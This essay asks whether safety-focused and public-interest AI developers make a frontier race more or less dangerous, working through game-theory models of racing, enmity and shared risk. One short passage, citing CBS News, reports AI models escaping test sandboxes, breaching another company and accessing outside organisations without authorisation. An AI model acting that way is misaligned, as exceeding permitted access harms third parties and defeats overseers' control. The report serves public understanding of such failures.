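# How safety-focused and public-interest AI developers change a competitive race

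## Who are the safety-focused entrants, and why do they join a race they fear?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few organisations can pay for it, and they compete for customers, researchers, chips and the advantage of being first. Many of the people who do this work think it could end very badly, because a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, or whoever controls it might use it against everyone else. Competition adds to the worry, since a developer that pauses to test its system can lose ground to one that does not.

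Several developers were founded because of this worry. A safety-focused developer's stated purpose is to put avoiding serious harm from AI ahead of being first or earning the most. A public-interest developer, often a nonprofit or a publicly funded body, has the stated purpose of benefiting the public rather than making a profit. Either kind is an entrant when it joins the race, and the developers already in the race are incumbents. The entrants' founders expect to make the race safer, while critics expect another competitor to speed it up.

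### Four entrants and what they do now

OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory. In its launch announcement on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and an institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The founders wanted AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "as possible". Donors pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received under $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from others, according to OpenAI (2024). Meanwhile, its leaders had concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, would cost much more than they had imagined.

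OpenAI is now a commercial giant. On 29 September 2026 it launched a mid-range model at a fifth of its flagship's price, in a price war with Anthropic, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. A day earlier, OpenAI had scrapped a stronger model that too often ignored instructions.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It took a different form from the start, as a company that sells AI models and has a safety mission. Gulf News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Anthropic plans to list its shares as early as November, and in its prospectus it warns investors of "existential risks to humanity" from AI.

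Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross in June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). He chose to sell nothing until the company has built superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The company's website promises "one goal and one product" and a business model that protects the research from short-term commercial pressure. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reported that the company was worth about $32 billion, although it had no product and had never given a public demonstration. Nvidia, the chipmaker, invested $5 billion in summer 2026. The protection from commercial pressure may be weakening. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes investors pressing for progress towards a launch, and one of them,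 Gavin Baker, said in August 2026 that a first model was days away, while Sutskever kept silent.

LawZero is unlike the other entrants. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, launched it as a nonprofit in June 2025 to put safety ahead of what LawZero (2025) calls "commercial imperatives". It began with $30 million and a little over 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Its project, Scientist AI, is non-agentic, meaning it would analyse and predict but not pursue goals of its own. The Canadian Press (2025) lists the intended uses as speeding up science, overseeing other developers' AI agents and improving the understanding of AI's risks. By January 2026 the Gates Foundation had joined the backers, and Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the research had raised his optimism "by a big margin". However,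 Bengio runs the project, and no outside test yet supports his judgement.

These four can affect the race in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same kind of product to the same customers. Safe Superintelligence competes only to build superintelligence and keeps its research secret, so until it releases something, it can make the world safer only by getting there first. LawZero is not trying to win, and its effect will depend on other developers using what it builds. More entrants keep arriving. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories in two years, with $23 billion between them, though only some make safety their purpose.

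### The founders' case

The argument for joining predates all four organisations. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and researchers would get start-up-style pay. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and is reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

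Anthropic makes the same basic argument in a more polished form. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, Anthropic concedes that building a technology it considers so dangerous is peculiar, and calls it a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

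Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest account of what a careful developer gains from taking part in the race, and most of it concerns research. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so nobody can study them on small ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need large models to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic says that in the worst case, where no safety technique works, its role would be to sound the alarm and help bring development to a halt.

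Commercial success is also part of the argument because it pays for frontier research and, according to the constitution, gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. The earlier essay adds that if safety work makes models more useful to customers, other developers gain a reason to invest in it. People at Anthropic hope for what they call a race to the top, in which a careful developer's success leads its rivals to raise their own safety standards.

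Another reason to join is to gain influence with governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, clearly feels the need for it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens the meeting of AI and politics to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Frontier developers do get to meet political leaders, but so far these meetings are evidence of access and little more. When six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were both at the White House, as CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. But so was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who dismisses warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei had called for the industry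 to slow down and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea, but that Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails.

OpenAI's founders had a further motive. In their private correspondence, they worried less about accidents than about who would end up in charge. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They had in mind Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind, and Musk himself, who was then seeking control of OpenAI. This concern is a reason to enter the race even if a rival's engineering is perfectly safe. The founders had also considered restraining themselves. In a November 2015 plan, which OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

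The argument for entry depends almost entirely on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless of whether the entrant abstains. Altman's email asserts a weak form of this, that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, and it may well be right. But the case for entry requires a stronger claim, that without the entrant others would reach the same capabilities at about the same time and with no more care. A founder can believe the weak form and still be wrong to enter if the new laboratory brings the date forward or makes the others hurry. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic did so is a separate historical question. The premise also becomes easier to defend each time a laboratory enters because of it. In 2015 Altman could name one feared incumbent, and six years later Anthropic's founders could point to OpenAI as well.

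Anthropic acknowledges part of the danger in its essay, saying that it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology but must not be so cautious that the most careful researchers only ever see obsolete models. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak argues that founders, funders and employees will all face strong incentives to accelerate. He objects that Anthropic neither discusses these incentives nor explains how its actions would change what other laboratories do. The second objection is about strategy, and game theory provides terms for analysing it.

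### A race between two developers

In a simple model, two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 that goes to whoever finishes first. Each chooses to be fast, at speed 4, or careful, at speed 1, and its chance of winning is its own speed divided by the sum of both speeds. Two developers at the same speed each win half the time, while a fast one beats a careful one four times in five. Economists call this a contest, a model in which each competitor's chance of winning depends on its performance relative to its rivals.

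The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize is 10% if the winner was careful and 40% if the winner was fast. The safety-performance tradeoff is the loss of speed or capability that a developer accepts for a given gain in safety. In this example, the developer drops from speed 4 to speed 1 to reduce the risk by 30 percentage points. Real developers face the same tradeoff, though it is harder to measure. When OpenAI shelved its model in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told CBS News of a "trade off" between a model that stays within its authorised task and one that keeps working when it hits an obstacle.

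If A is fast and B is careful, A wins 80% of the time and keeps the prize in 60% of those wins, so its average payoff is 48. The other entries are calculated the same way, and each pair lists A's payoff first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 45, 45 | 18, 48 |
| **A fast** | 48, 18 | 30, 30 |

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. If B is careful, A's best response is to be fast, since 48 beats 45. If B is fast, A's best response is still to be fast, since 30 beats 18. The same is true for B, so both go fast. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both would prefer that both be careful, but they cannot reach that outcome by acting separately.

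This result depends on both developers caring about a disaster only because they would lose the prize. If A is instead safety-focused, and its founders count a disaster as a further loss of 400, whoever causes it, then A's best response is to be careful whatever B does. B still goes fast, so the chance of disaster falls only modestly, from 40% to 34%, because A wins just one race in five.

The same numbers illustrate the founders' premise. If B has no rival and loses nothing by waiting, it does best to be careful, and the risk is 10%. If a careful A then enters out of concern for safety, B has a reason to hurry, and the risk rises to 34%. Now suppose that two incumbents are already racing at full speed, with a risk of 40%. If a careful third developer enters, it wins one time in nine, both incumbents still do best to go fast, and the risk falls to about 37%. The same entrant with the same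 good intentions can therefore be harmful or mildly helpful, depending on whether the incumbents would have gone fast anyway.

Altman could have replied that Google would not have been careful even without a rival. In the example, he would be right if B's managers thought fast work was nearly as safe as slow work, or if B wanted the prize soon for reasons unrelated to any rival. B would then go fast even alone, at a risk of 40%, and A's entry would lower the risk to 34%. Founders and critics disagree largely about how an incumbent would behave without a rival, which is hard to observe once one has entered.

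### What entry changes

The example mixes together several effects of entry that can point in opposite directions.

A careful developer could help by winning the race. How much it helps this way depends on how likely it is to win and how much safer its system is than the one that would otherwise have come first. A developer that gives up too much speed is unlikely to win, so it contributes little this way, however safe its work. Safe Superintelligence says it can avoid this problem by advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which implies that the tradeoff is small or that better research can remove it.

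A new entrant may also add danger even if no other developer changes its behaviour. In the example, only the winner can cause the disaster, so an extra developer matters only through its effect on who wins. If every developer in the race can cause one, each entrant adds a source of danger. Events in the summer of 2026 gave some reason to take that possibility seriously, because they involved two companies that had not won the race. CBS News reports that OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, and that Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access by Claude to outside organisations during its own tests.

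Rivals may change their choices in response to a new entrant. A lone incumbent might start to hurry, while another rival might raise its standards because customers have come to expect them. The price war between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that developers watch each other and respond on price, but it doesn't show whether they respond by becoming more or less careful about safety.

Finally, practices and research spread. If an entrant finds a way to be safe that slows development less, every developer that adopts it has more reason to be careful. Suppose A publishes a technique that lets any careful developer move at speed 3 instead of 1. A fast developer now beats a careful one only four times in seven, and being careful becomes the best response for both, even if B cares only about the prize. The risk falls to 10%. No other change in the example does as much good. A does not have to win,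 but B must adopt the technique, and it must work as well as advertised. LawZero is betting almost entirely on this route.

How much these effects matter depends on whether the entrant adds a competitor or replaces one. In the example, the risk falls to about 37% if a careful developer joins two fast ones, and to 34% if it replaces one of them, which also keeps the number of competitors the same. Founders who speak of not ceding ground to less careful developers tend to imagine replacing one. Anthropic has partly done this, since it took researchers from OpenAI and has overtaken it in revenue. OpenAI also lost Sutskever when he left to start his own company. But OpenAI is still cutting prices and training new models, so the field has grown by at least one developer each time.

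## Does one more developer make the race more dangerous?

In a hypothetical race, two equally strong developers each have a 20% chance of building a system that causes a disaster. A third developer, just as strong but more careful, joins with a 10% chance. Whether it makes the world safer or more dangerous depends on whose system can cause the disaster.

Under winner-only risk, only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the earlier race between A and B. Each developer is equally likely to win, so the total risk is the average of their separate risks. It is 20% with two incumbents and 16.7% with the entrant, which wins a third of the time. Under every-developer risk, any developer in the race can cause a disaster, so all of them must avoid one. Two incumbents both do so with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which leaves a 36% risk. Adding the entrant raises the risk to 42.4%, even though it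 is the most careful of the three.

| | Winner-only risk | Every-developer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two incumbents | 20% | 36% |
| The entrant joins them | 16.7% | 42.4% |
| The entrant replaces one of them | 15% | 28% |

Replacing an incumbent helps under both winner-only and every-developer risk. Joining the incumbents helps only under winner-only risk, and only if they don't hurry so much in response that their own risk rises from 20% to 25% each. Under every-developer risk, the entrant adds danger, and to offset it must make the incumbents careful enough to cut their own risk from 20% to about 15.7% each.

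Winner-only risk fits a disaster that only the world's most powerful system could cause, provided the winner then keeps everyone else from causing one. Every-developer risk fits accidents with systems that are powerful but not the most powerful. The 42.4% figure also assumes that the three developers fail independently, but real systems have a lot in common. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, stress that developers increasingly build on the same methods, so a flaw in one system is likely to be present in the others. In the extreme case, where the entrant fails only when the incumbents would have failed anyway, one more developer adds no danger.

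In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger at any moment depends only on the most advanced technology anyone is developing. A developer that trails the leader then adds no danger directly, while one that pushes the frontier forward adds danger even if it never earns a profit. Their model has two identical firms that choose when to stop developing for good. If each can immediately see what the other does, the frontier advances at least as far as it would with only one firm, and can go further.

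### How a narrow lead costs safety

These calculations all take each developer's carefulness as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how careful the teams would choose to be, and later models of AI races still build on its results. It assumes winner-only risk. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

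A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how bad a rival's victory is for a team compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it finds losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

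Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the strongest leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then receive about s − Δ, its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it receives (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better to overtake it, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is larger than e.

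The leader's safety therefore depends on the size of its lead. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader has a capability of 1.0 and a second team has 0.6. The lead is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If a third team enters with a capability of 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%, even though the new team does not win. A new team with a capability of 0.5 changes nothing. One with 1.5 takes a lead of 0.5, which is enough for total safety, and the risk falls to zero. An entrant raises the risk most when its capability is close to the leader's, whether just below or just above it.

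Nobody knows in advance where an entrant will end up, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate average risks. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. They compare three situations: the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

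| What the teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every row. When the teams know nothing, each new team lowers everyone's chance of winning, so a team has less to lose by winning unsafely. When they know everything, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two.

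Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. These races are fairly safe even with two teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

More surprisingly, the table also shows that risk in the model is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that cannot tell whether the race is close has no reason to cut corners when it is. It is less clear whether knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

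Knowing whether a rival has stopped, however, can make the race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may race until disaster strikes if this news travels slowly, but under mild conditions they always stop eventually if it travels fast enough. By this reasoning, openness can increase the danger when a developer publishes its test scores, but reduce it when the developer lets outsiders check whether it has paused.

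Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. When capabilities are public and μ is smaller than e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. Going from two teams to three has the same effect as raising enmity by a third. A third team would therefore make the race safer if its arrival lowered everyone's enmity by more than a quarter. A public-interest developer might hope to do this if its rivals believed it would share the benefits of winning.

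Bova and colleagues work out a contract with this effect, in which every firm pledges part of any enormous profits to good causes. In their version, the pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign. If the firms pledge half and consider such donations 20% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by about 44%.

OpenAI's founders feared that DeepMind would win, and in the model that fear counts as high enmity. High enmity draws a team into the race, but it is also what makes an additional team so dangerous.

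Armstrong and colleagues' result applies to adding an ordinary competitor. All the teams in their model have the same goals and enmity, and none gives up its chance of winning because it cares more than the others about avoiding a disaster. The model therefore shows the risk added by one more team, and a safety-focused developer would have to differ from the other teams in ways that outweigh that risk.

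### Speed and safety from one budget

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, choosing more safety directly reduces a team's speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains this tradeoff more clearly. Firms in its model have scarce resources and cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

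They then spread the same total resources over more firms and find that the industry as a whole spends more on speed, and that AGI, when it comes, is more likely to end in catastrophe. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, explains that as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety in order to outpace the others. The prize for being first is enough to cause this, even if no firm becomes greedier or more reckless.

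The assumption that safety work slows developers down is plausible but hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists delays for further testing as a competitive risk, but it also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on how well these work in the long run is still limited. If customers come to insist on safe products, part of the tradeoff between safety and speed disappears, along with part of the result that depends on it.

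Economists disagree about whether each extra competitor adds danger. One of the three, Polborn, had reached a different result a year earlier in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), which opens with the wartime race between the American and German nuclear projects. In its model, the danger arises when a second competitor enters, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. All the players end up at the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. In such a race, a careful newcomer that replaced an incumbent would help only if that incumbent was the most reckless player.

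Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make firms too slow. In their model, two firms choose whether to release an AI system now or test it first, and each can learn from what happens to the other's customers. A large first-mover advantage leads to premature release, the familiar race to the bottom. But when testing reveals little, a firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's release, and then fewer systems come out early than would be best for the two firms together. This result depends on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. That assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it does not hold for an irreversible disaster, the kind that safety-focused founders worry about most.

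### Why more laboratories find it harder to slow down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of the number of developers in months and percentages. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory has its own computing power and decides how much of it to use to make models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slowing down gives safety research more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the time spent at each dangerous level.

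In this model, every developer is a source of risk, because a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain. The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early gives a moderate advantage. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Gan's central idea is a hurdle, the amount of danger that one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. If a common rule moved all the laboratories together, delay would cost them only the wait, and the hurdle would equal the monthly discount rate, r. For laboratories that race, the hurdle is

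N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

Both parts grow with N, the number of laboratories. As N rises, each laboratory's speed accounts for a smaller fraction of the total danger, so a laboratory that slows down alone gains less safety. Each laboratory also has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize's share, π, falls as the field grows, but not by enough to offset the extra rivals.

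| Laboratories | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The hurdles are measured in cumulative hazard, a running total of danger that determines the probability of catastrophe. Five laboratories take as long as four and carry the same risk, because both groups spend the maximum of 95%, with the other 5% reserved for safety. Under a common rule, the hurdle for three laboratories would be only 0.25% a month, and they would take 69 months with a 6% risk.

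These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from the model, and then chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The model's own results are the direction and rough size of the change when a laboratory joins or leaves.

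It also requires the risk to be high. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three laboratories race at the speed Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give medians of 5% to 10%, although he argues that the risk during a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

Another assumption makes the entrant look less dangerous. In the calculations above, Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given speed, so three laboratories are no more dangerous than two unless they go faster. The whole rise from 53% to 75% comes from the increase in speed. This isolates the strategic effect, but it leaves out the fact that a new laboratory is one more place where something can go wrong.

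Gan therefore also tries the alternative, in which each laboratory brings a fixed hazard of its own. The incentive to hurry no longer grows without limit. By his formula, the hurdle peaks at 8.3% a month with three laboratories and falls to 7.5% with five, the same as with two. Adding laboratories reduces the prize each can expect but not the hazard each brings, so each may race less hard as others join. Total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one laboratory to five, because there are more sources of danger. He presents this as a numerical finding, not a general law.

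### Does the entrant divide the pool or enlarge it?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a fixed pool of resources divided among more firms, while in Gan's model each additional laboratory brings its own computing power, so the industry grows. Both find that adding developers raises the risk, but it matters whether a real entrant takes resources from existing developers or adds to the total.

In the first model, the arrival of a developer with new money is equivalent to dividing the existing pool of resources among more firms, then adding enough to restore each firm to its previous level. The division raises the risk. The added resources always bring AGI sooner, and beyond a critical number of firms they raise the risk further. With few firms, they can leave more room for safety, which counteracts the risk from the division.

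If the entrant takes people from an existing developer, the risk depends on which one, even if the founders are equally careful in both cases. In the earlier example, the leader had a capability of 1.0, the second team had 0.6, the enmity was 0.5 and the risk was 20%. If a group leaves the leader, which drops to 0.8, and founds a laboratory with a capability of 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%. If the group instead leaves the second team, and both halves end up at 0.4 or below, the leader is at least 0.6 ahead and can choose total safety without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

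Safety-focused developers have both drawn researchers away from existing laboratories and increased total spending. Experienced researchers left OpenAI, one of the strongest laboratories, for Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. But Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence did not come out of OpenAI's budget, and investors have kept funding the incumbents. Over a year or two, the supply of top researchers is probably close to fixed, while the supply of capital clearly is not, so a typical entrant spreads the same researchers across more developers while adding to the money spent.

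LawZero is a partial exception. It has attracted some researchers and a little philanthropic money, but it is not trying to win the race, so most of the reasoning about the number of developers does not apply to it. The UChicago Harris account also makes a case for a careful, publicly supported project, which would have a government's resources and different reasons for using them.

### What if everyone reasons this way?

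People who take the danger of AGI seriously often ask why anyone is still building it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students react this way at first, and that they are usually told AGI is an arms race. The founders' version of this answer is that others will build AGI anyway, so it is better if they build it themselves.

A purely selfish version of this reasoning explains the most striking result in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' paper. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms below a critical market size and a negative one above it, but they race in both cases. In the university's account, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

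In another invented example, winning is worth 100, and every group loses 100 if there is a disaster, whether or not it is in the race. Two developers are racing with a total risk of disaster of 20%, and each additional developer adds 3 percentage points. All developers are equally likely to win. Five outside groups are deciding whether to join.

| Developers in the race | Risk of disaster | Average payoff to each developer | Average payoff to a group outside |
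|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 23% | 2.7 | −23 |
| 4 | 26% | −7.5 | −26 |
| 5 | 29% | −14.8 | −29 |
| 6 | 32% | −20.7 | −32 |
| 7 | 35% | −25.7 | −35 |

Once a fourth developer joins, everyone in the race would prefer that nobody built the technology, an outcome worth 0. Each group still does better by joining than by staying out. The last, for example, gets −25.7 if it joins and −32 if it doesn't. But when all five join, each gets −25.7, compared with −20 if all five had stayed out. Their joining also raises the risk for everyone else from 20% to 35%.

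The five groups would need an enforceable agreement to stay out, because trust would not be enough. Even if one group were certain that the other four would stay out, it would do better by joining (2.7) than by staying out (−20).

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, the mathematics that investors use to value the option of waiting. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. It also claims that a larger shared catastrophe would not restrain them, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume that a firm that stays out suffers the disaster anyway. But the behaviour they describe is recognisable. Fudenberg and Koh recount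 that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Such statements are easy to make, though, and an executive who privately thought the risk was small could make them too.

The claim that a larger catastrophe deters no one holds only if each group thinks its own entry adds little to the danger. If the disaster in the example meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the first outside group to join would gain about 26 from its chance of the prize but lose 30 from the three extra percentage points of risk, so it would stay out. This matters especially for safety-focused founders, because they give a disaster the most weight. The fact that a disaster would harm them even if they stayed out is a good reason to join for someone who mainly wants the prize, but not for someone who mainly wants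 to avoid the disaster, unless joining makes it less likely.

Founders believe that their entry will make the race safer, because they expect to be more careful than the others. Even if they are more careful, the effect depends on the type of risk. If five new developers, each with a risk of 10%, join the two incumbents from the start of this section and the incumbents do not react, the total falls from 20% to 12.9% under winner-only risk but rises from 36% to 62% under every-developer risk.

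## Do rivals slow down or speed up when one developer is careful?

Incumbents will probably change their behavior when a careful developer joins them or when one of them slows down. A slower rival lets the others take more care without falling behind, but it also improves their chances of winning, which gives them a reason to hurry.

If a developer's caution makes its rivals more cautious, caution is a strategic complement, and the developer does more good than its own restraint does directly. If its caution makes them less cautious, caution is a strategic substitute, and the rivals undo some of that good.

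Armstrong and colleagues' model contains both forces. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety of 0.8 and the risk was 20%. If a safety-focused leader insists on total safety instead, the second team can overtake it with a safety of just under 0.6, where before it would have had to go below 0.4. This eases the pressure to cut corners, but winning is now worth about 0.6 to the second team and letting the leader win is worth only 0.5. The second team therefore overtakes, and the risk doubles to 40%.

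### What a rival gains from one more month

Gan works out which force is stronger when several laboratories race. In his model, each laboratory that survives keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. When a rival slows down, a catastrophe becomes less likely, but by the same proportion whatever speed a laboratory chooses, so the lower risk gives the laboratory no reason to change its speed. It responds to a rival's speed only because they are competing for the prize.

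If a laboratory has a chance p of winning the prize, arriving a month earlier increases what it expects to have by the fraction

κ × Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

where κ, as before, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds. When a rival slows down, p rises. The top of the fraction then grows as long as p is below one half, because a head start does more for a laboratory with a fair chance than for an outsider. This is the prize becoming easier to take. The bottom grows too, because the laboratory now has more to lose in a catastrophe, and this is the pressure easing.

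Near a symmetric race, in which all N laboratories are equally fast, the second effect is stronger and rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

If Π/B is smaller than this, they speed up.

| Laboratories | The prize must exceed B by a factor of | Prize's share of the industry's total value at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 15 | 75% |

A head start is worth most to a laboratory when its chance of winning, p, is even, because p(1 − p) is then at its highest. With two laboratories, each already has an even chance, so one laboratory's slowdown cannot make a head start more valuable to the other, and any prize, however small, is enough to make the other slow down too. In a larger field, each laboratory starts with a small chance, so a head start becomes more valuable to it as a rival drops back.

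Suppose one of three labs slows down enough to raise the others' chances of winning from 33% to 40% each. If the prize is worth the same as B, their gain from arriving a month earlier rises from 1.25% to 1.29%, so they speed up. If the prize is worth nine times B, that gain falls from 3.75% to 3.52%, so they slow down.

Nobody has measured this ratio for real developers. Five of the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 build frontier models: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. If they were equally strong, the prize would have to be worth more than 15 times what each keeps whether or not it wins. People might well believe the prize is that large if they expect the first superintelligence to decide everything, but not if they expect several large companies to keep sharing a market, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

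Even a very large prize does not guarantee that rivals will slow down, because it also makes them race harder. In Gan's calculations, three laboratories competing for a prize worth nine times B each devote the maximum 95% of their computing power to capability. By his formulas, if one of them stopped altogether, the other two would still want to exceed that maximum, so they would stay at 95%.

### How much one laboratory's restraint achieves

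In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories race for a prize worth exactly three times B. They start from the earlier result for three laboratories, with 50% of computing power spent on capability and a 75% risk of catastrophe. Because the size of the prize puts them exactly at the threshold, a small slowdown by one laboratory doesn't affect the others, but a large one does.

| Careful laboratory's spending on capability | Each rival's spending | Risk if one laboratory is careful | Risk if a common rule binds all three | Share of the rule's benefit that one achieves |
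|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In Gan's model, rivals slow down slightly when one laboratory is more careful. If that laboratory almost stops, the risk falls by 18 percentage points. By Gan's formulas, about 14 of those points come from its own systems becoming far less dangerous, and only about 4 from its rivals' slower pace.

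A common rule restrains every laboratory rather than just one, so even a purely commercial firm has a reason to want it. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita warns against assuming that every call for industry-wide rules is public-spirited, since such rules also free a firm from the pressure to keep up with its rivals.

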